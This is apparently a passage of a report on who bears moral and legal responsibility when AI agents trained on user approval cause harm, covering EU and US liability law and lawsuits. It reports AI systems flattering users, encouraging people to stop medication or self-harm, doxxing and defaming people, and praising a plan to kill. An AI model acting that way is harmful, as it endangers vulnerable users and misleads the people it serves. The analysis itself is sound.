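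A developer that lets users' ratings shape its model is in much the same position as the dean. No user can guarantee that the model stays honest, but the developer could have refused to train on the ratings. For harm in particular, someone is sure to be responsible if one person can always prevent it. The hobbyist couldn't predict which posts would be cruel, but he could have prevented them all by switching off the agent.

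The definition is narrower than ordinary blame. If all three committee members voted to dismiss a colleague out of spite, most people would blame them, although none of them alone could have guaranteed a different result. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, also show that no efficient general method exists for checking a procedure for responsibility gaps, even when each person acts only once, in a fixed order. Giving a named person the power and the duty to stop an agent is much simpler than looking for gaps afterwards.

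### A shared duty to change the process

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for someone to blame often misses what matters. Her last book, published in 2011, describes a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't afford the deposit on another. Her landlord, the letting agents and the city's planners may all have behaved decently and legally. But their ordinary choices, combined with many other people's, leave people like her at risk of homelessness.

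Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to such an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility concerns what people do next and doesn't imply guilt. People can meet it only by acting with others, for example through a campaign or a union. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, their benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise. Victims share the responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change.

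If training chatbots on approval regularly harms vulnerable people, developers would have the largest share of this duty, since they choose the rewards. Users would have a smaller share, which they could meet by reporting harmful answers, supporting independent monitoring, or pressing companies to stop treating a thumbs-up as proof of a good answer. Young's view less clearly covers the planning agent, because she was writing about widespread social injustice, and one cruel agent in one town may just need someone to switch it off.

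The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that a duty can't remain forward-looking indefinitely. Someone who has ignored a duty for years has failed to fulfil it, and it seems fair to blame them. The objection is strong for a developer that learns of the harm and keeps the same reward, but weaker for a single user, who has little power to change anything.

### A user's tap and an operator's absence

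Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she should open a café, gets a flattering answer and gives it a thumbs-up. The developer trains the model on her rating and millions of others, and the new version encourages a stranger to stop taking his medication. Her case differs from that of the hobbyist, who left his agent running for weeks without reading its posts.

| Position | The user | The hobbyist |
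|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions for blame | Not to blame, because she had no reason to suspect harm | To blame for failing to check |
| Responsibility gap | Not to blame | To blame for what he could have caught by supervising the agent |
| Accepted risk | Not to blame, because she released nothing | To blame for the risk he took |
| Expected harm of a single act | Acted wrongly only if the likely harm outweighed the good | Acted wrongly, since checking would have cost him little |
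| Power to guarantee a different outcome | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Duty to organise with strangers | None, because she can't see or contact the other raters | Doesn't arise, because he can act alone |
| Forward-looking duty | A small share | A larger share, if the duty applies at all |

The user is not to blame for what happened to the stranger under any of these positions, and the hobbyist is to blame under most of them. Even Matthias's argument doesn't excuse the hobbyist, because it applies only when supervision is impossible or too expensive. The main disagreement about the user is whether she has any duty at all. She may have a small one on Young's view, but she has none under the positions concerned only with blame.

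The blame each person deserves changes with what they know. If the user had read about people harmed by flattering chatbots, and gave a thumbs-up to an answer that praised her for giving up her medication, she would have some reason to think she was encouraging something dangerous. She would still have little control over the result, so she would deserve little blame. A resident who upvotes the clerk's address deserves more, because the victim and the danger are both obvious.

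The positions differ most on how to judge a careful operator. Suppose the hobbyist had read every post on the day it appeared, forbidden the agent to name private individuals, and switched it off within an hour of the first violation. The clerk's address might still have been public for up to an hour. Under the usual conditions, he would deserve little or no blame, and List could call the episode an accident. On the accepted-risk view, he would still have to answer for the decision to run the agent, and he would be at fault if the danger to people like the clerk outweighed the agent's benefits to the town. By Naumov and Tao's definition, he would be responsible however careful he had been, because he could have chosen never to start the agent.

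## Who is legally liable

A court can order a company to pay for harm without finding that anyone deserves blame, so the law can compensate some victims even when moral responsibility is unclear. Suppose a firm sells a health-coaching agent under its own brand. The agent runs on another company's model, which that company retrains weekly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users like hearing that they know their own bodies best. After some months, the agent tells a man with epilepsy that he is right to stop taking his tablets. He stops, has a seizure and breaks his hip.

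The man could sue the firm that operates the agent or the developer of the model. In most legal systems he would have two kinds of claim. In negligence, he must prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused his injury. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which means that a reasonable company could have anticipated harm of this kind, if not the exact events. In product liability, he must prove that the product had a defect that caused the injury. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Where this liability is strict, a company can't escape it by proving that it was careful.

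### Software that keeps learning after its sale

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets new strict liability rules for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products. Software counts as a product under the new rules, even when it runs on a remote server.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software still within the manufacturer's control. Without that exception, the rule would give the manufacturer of a crowd-steered agent close to a complete defence, since the agent may have been harmless when it was sold. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that retrains its model every week clearly has control. The seller of an agent that changes only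 through its own notes probably does too, if the seller can still update the software.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias argues nearly the opposite, that unpredictable behaviour is a reason to excuse the manufacturer.

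A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so the company's own ignorance is irrelevant. This defence would hardly work for flattery, which researchers and OpenAI had described publicly by 2025, but it might work for a behaviour that nobody had seen before.

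The new rules may eventually apply to some older agents. According to the preamble, continuous learning can modify an AI system so substantially that the law should treat it as newly supplied. That would also restart the ten-year period in which injured people can claim. But unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial only if it creates or increases a hazard and the manufacturer didn't foresee the change in its original risk assessment. A developer that had predicted the drift could therefore argue that its agent shouldn't be treated as newly supplied.

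Each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws, and eight other countries as having published bills. Germany was one of the eight, and its parliament held the first reading on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law*. National laws will differ. For example, Finland's bill leaves out the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and several others keep it.

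### The companies, the platform and the crowd

The coaching firm counts as a manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own brand, even though it didn't train the model. The developer is liable too if its model was a defective component. The man can demand the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. If the developer is outside the European Union, he can also claim from the product's importer. The firm can't avoid this liability through its terms of service.

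The directive doesn't cover an operator like the hobbyist, who runs an agent for a small town and sells nothing. It also doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. The clerk would have to sue the hobbyist under ordinary national law, arguing, for example, that it was careless to leave an agent unsupervised for weeks.

Agency law, the law on people who act for others, may help to decide how far an operator is liable for what an agent does. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use and when it should ask for permission. Kolt thinks agency law can clarify such problems, but its usual remedies may fail when agents make decisions very quickly, at large scale, and in ways people can't interpret.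 Agency law gives little reason to hold a crowd liable. In the American definition that Kolt quotes, an agent acts on someone's behalf and under that person's control, and both agree to this. The residents who upvoted the jokes never agreed that the agent would act for them, and had no control over it.

An app store that only connects buyers with sellers normally isn't liable under the directive. It can become liable if it makes the agent look like its own product and fails to identify a responsible company within a month of a request. The forum where residents vote on posts doesn't supply the agent, but under separate European rules, if it knows it is hosting illegal content, it must act quickly to keep its protection from liability.

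The users who clicked thumbs-up are the least likely to pay. They supplied no product, and anyone suing them for negligence would have to show that a reasonable person would have foreseen the injury and that one click among millions helped to cause it. Under the directive, a company's liability doesn't shrink when somebody else's act also contributed to the harm, so the firm would owe the full amount even if a court decided that users' ratings were the main reason for the bad advice. But a court can reduce the award if the injured man was also at fault, perhaps because he ignored his doctor's warnings.

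### Harm that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't compensate for financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own, and companies can't claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, under which the bank's customers bear any losses its AI agent causes. A European customer who lost money this way would need another legal basis to recover it.

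| Victim | Main harm | Covered by the directive? | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man with epilepsy | Broken hip | Yes | Negligence |
| Customers of the booking agent | Lost fares | No | Breach of contract |
| The planning clerk | Published address, distress | No, because the hobbyist isn't in business | Privacy or harassment |
| Scott Shambaugh | Damaged reputation | No | Defamation |
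| Hugging Face | Break-in to its servers | No | Negligence or computer-crime law |

Most of the harms that agents have actually caused in these examples are therefore outside Europe's strictest rules.

### Feedback loops in the AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before and after they reach the market, comes close to describing crowd steering. It applies to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Their suppliers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must deal with any such "feedback loops" (European Commission, *Article 15*).

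Suppose an agent that sorts job applications shows managers 80 men and 20 women. The managers have no preference and approve half of each group, which gives 40 men and 10 women. An agent that learns only from the number of approvals will infer that managers prefer men by four to one, and will show them even fewer women next time. Article 15(4) requires the supplier to prevent or correct this.

The rule fits other kinds of crowd steering less well. An agent that becomes crueller because readers enjoy cruelty has a feedback loop, but it isn't clear that its posts are "biased" in the sense the rule intends. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. But a crowd may not disrupt performance, and if the operator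 measures performance by upvotes, the crowd could even improve it. Another part of Article 15 covers unauthorised attacks that poison training data, but ordinary users who click a button are doing what the supplier invited them to do.

The rule also covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and controlling critical infrastructure. A general chatbot, the booking agent and the planning agent wouldn't normally qualify. The health-coaching agent might qualify if the law treated it as a medical device.

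Suppliers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* reproduces the duty to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This monitoring is much better suited to catching gradual drift than a single test before launch. Amendments in 2026 dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that suppliers must still monitor and that the Commission must publish guidance by September 2027.

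The same amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. It is unclear whether learning from users would count as a design change.

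A breach of the AI Act doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation, and fines from the AI Office go into the EU budget. But a breach can help a victim win a product liability case. If a product violates a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court must presume the product is defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### AB 316 and Section 230

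In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Under one common test, a product's design is defective if a feasible alternative would have been safer and worth its cost. California also lets plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company or person who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the man with epilepsy sued in California, neither company could defend itself by saying that the agent had taught itself to give bad advice.

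AB 316 doesn't create a new kind of liability, so the man would still have to prove a defect or negligence. The defendants could still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. A developer might therefore use the same facts to argue that it couldn't have foreseen what users would reward. Since the GPT-4o update, it would be hard for a developer to claim it couldn't have foreseen that users would reward flattery.

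A second possible defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. It covers information "provided by another information content provider". Whether it protects an AI system's own output is unsettled. Companies can argue that a model builds its answers from other people's writing and the user's request. But the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible even in part for creating the information, and the developer's model composes the sentences. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection for this reason.

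Feedback from a crowd probably wouldn't change the answer. A user's thumbs-up makes certain kinds of sentence more likely, but the user doesn't write them. A website that only hosts an agent someone else runs has a much stronger case for protection under Section 230. A forum could plausibly claim that protection for the planning agent's posts, while xAI would find it harder to claim for Grok's.

### Training for approval as a defective design

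*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, shows how plaintiffs can base a product liability claim on a model's training for approval. Matthew and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent, with features such as stored memories, a humanlike manner and constant agreement. They also allege that the model encouraged Adam's suicidal thinking and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI rushed its safety tests. Seven more suits with similar allegations about GPT-4o followed in California in November 2025, on behalf of people who had died by suicide or suffered delusions and other harm.

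The plaintiffs must first persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. They then argue that the training and features that made it agreeable were design choices, that a safer alternative existed, and that the agreeable design contributed to the injury. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, to proceed where they concerned the app's design. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but did not decide whether the design was defective.

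In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited trying to get around its safeguards. It said that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also invoked Section 230.

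Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update that it later withdrew, so that update can't have contributed to his death. The Raines therefore have to rely on how OpenAI designed and trained earlier versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's admission about user ratings is evidence that such training can go wrong, but it isn't direct evidence about the model he used.

State attorneys general can also sue companies under consumer protection laws. A state that proves a company misled consumers can often win penalties without proving that a particular answer injured a particular person, so such a case may avoid some of the problems of proof that families face.

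### Which feedback caused which behaviour

Suppose the man with epilepsy claims that the developer was negligent to train on users' approval. Before the developer did so, the agent endorsed stopping medication in 2 per cent of conversations like his, and afterwards in 5 per cent. Of every five people who now get this advice, two would have got it anyway. The chance that the training is to blame in his case is therefore

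(5 − 2) / 5 = 60 per cent

An American civil court normally requires causation to be more likely than not, so 60 per cent would be enough. But if the rate had risen only from 2 to 3 per cent, the chance that the training caused a given victim's harm would be 33 per cent, and every victim could lose on this point even though the training caused a third of the cases. A claim of this sort succeeds only if the training more than doubled the risk. The calculation assumes that the man is typical and that the training never prevented bad advice that someone would otherwise have received.

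A plaintiff can avoid much of the difficulty of proving where an agent's behaviour came from by arguing that the advice itself shows the defect. An AI health coach that tells people with epilepsy to stop their medication is unsafe, whoever or whatever taught it to. The origin matters more when the plaintiff accuses a company of training the agent carelessly, or when someone wants to hold particular users liable.

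If the origin does matter, the best evidence would be a comparison with an otherwise identical model that never learned from the ratings. Han and colleagues made such a model for Meta's chatbot, but only a company with the original data and a great deal of computing power could make one. Under the new directive, a claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The preamble extends this to new documents that the defendant compiles from existing information, but this probably doesn't cover training a new model. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's bill lets courts order such documents, while Finland's lets them order only how existing evidence is presented.

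The directive also lowers the standard of proof when technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively hard to prove. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or effect is likely, and the company must disprove it. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. Courts must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose required evidence or if the product lacks legally required activity records.

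The man must still show that the advice influenced him, because he might have stopped his tablets anyway. Courts can decide whether a chatbot influenced someone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he committed the crime, but did not decide whether the company behind it was liable.

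### When nobody can find the operator

Good evidence is of little use if the victim can't identify anyone to hold liable. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously, and only after the agent's attack on Shambaugh had become news. In the United States, a victim can often sue an unnamed person and ask the court to order a website or internet provider to identify that person. This takes time and money, and it may lead only to a false name or a server abroad.

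The victim could turn to the developer of the model instead. Under the European directive, a court judging the model's safety must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, which could include software that gives an agent a memory. The developer could answer that its model was safe and the operator's instructions caused the harm. If nobody is liable, or the liable parties have no money, the directive lets countries pay victims of defective products from a compensation scheme but doesn't require them to create one.

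In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose connecting every agent's actions to an owner. An agent would act through an "A-corp", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. Each action would carry a digital certificate, and the law wouldn't recognise a contract or payment without one. A victim could sue the company for its assets, and also sue the owners if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

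The A-corp proposal is meant to influence the agents as well as their owners. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an agent that could lose these in court would have a reason to avoid causing harm. Arbel and colleagues stress that this doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They think voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough and that the law would have to require A-corps in some cases.

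A generous crowd could weaken this incentive. Suppose followers give an agent $1,000 for each cruel post, and one victim in 50 sues successfully and wins $20,000. The expected cost of a cruel post is $400, so the agent profits from writing more. Larger awards would help only if the company could pay them, and an owner could give a risky agent its own company with very little money. A law could address this by requiring insurance. Stopping someone from running an agent without a certificate would be harder, because an agent can publish an insulting blog post without a contract or a bank account.

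Krook is sceptical of holding AI systems themselves responsible for crimes, mainly for practical reasons, and would instead extend the criminal liability of people and companies. Most serious crimes require intent or some other guilty state of mind. If an agent commits a crime its user never asked for, perhaps nobody had the required state of mind. Krook proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, separate offences for people who knowingly get around an agent's safeguards, and strict liability for developers where they endanger the public. These rules would make it easier to hold the hobbyist liable than existing criminal law does. But they could also punish an operator who took every sensible precaution, and courts would have to decide which risks of such a new technology are common knowledge.

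The dispute in Europe is about whether to bring back the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. The directive would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, and could have helped people like the clerk, whose losses the product liability rules don't cover. In an October 2026 debate, socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to also cover testing and development, which would matter for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

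Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission has argued that the AI Act is sufficient for autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and fine them. These powers may prevent some harm, but they don't compensate people already harmed.
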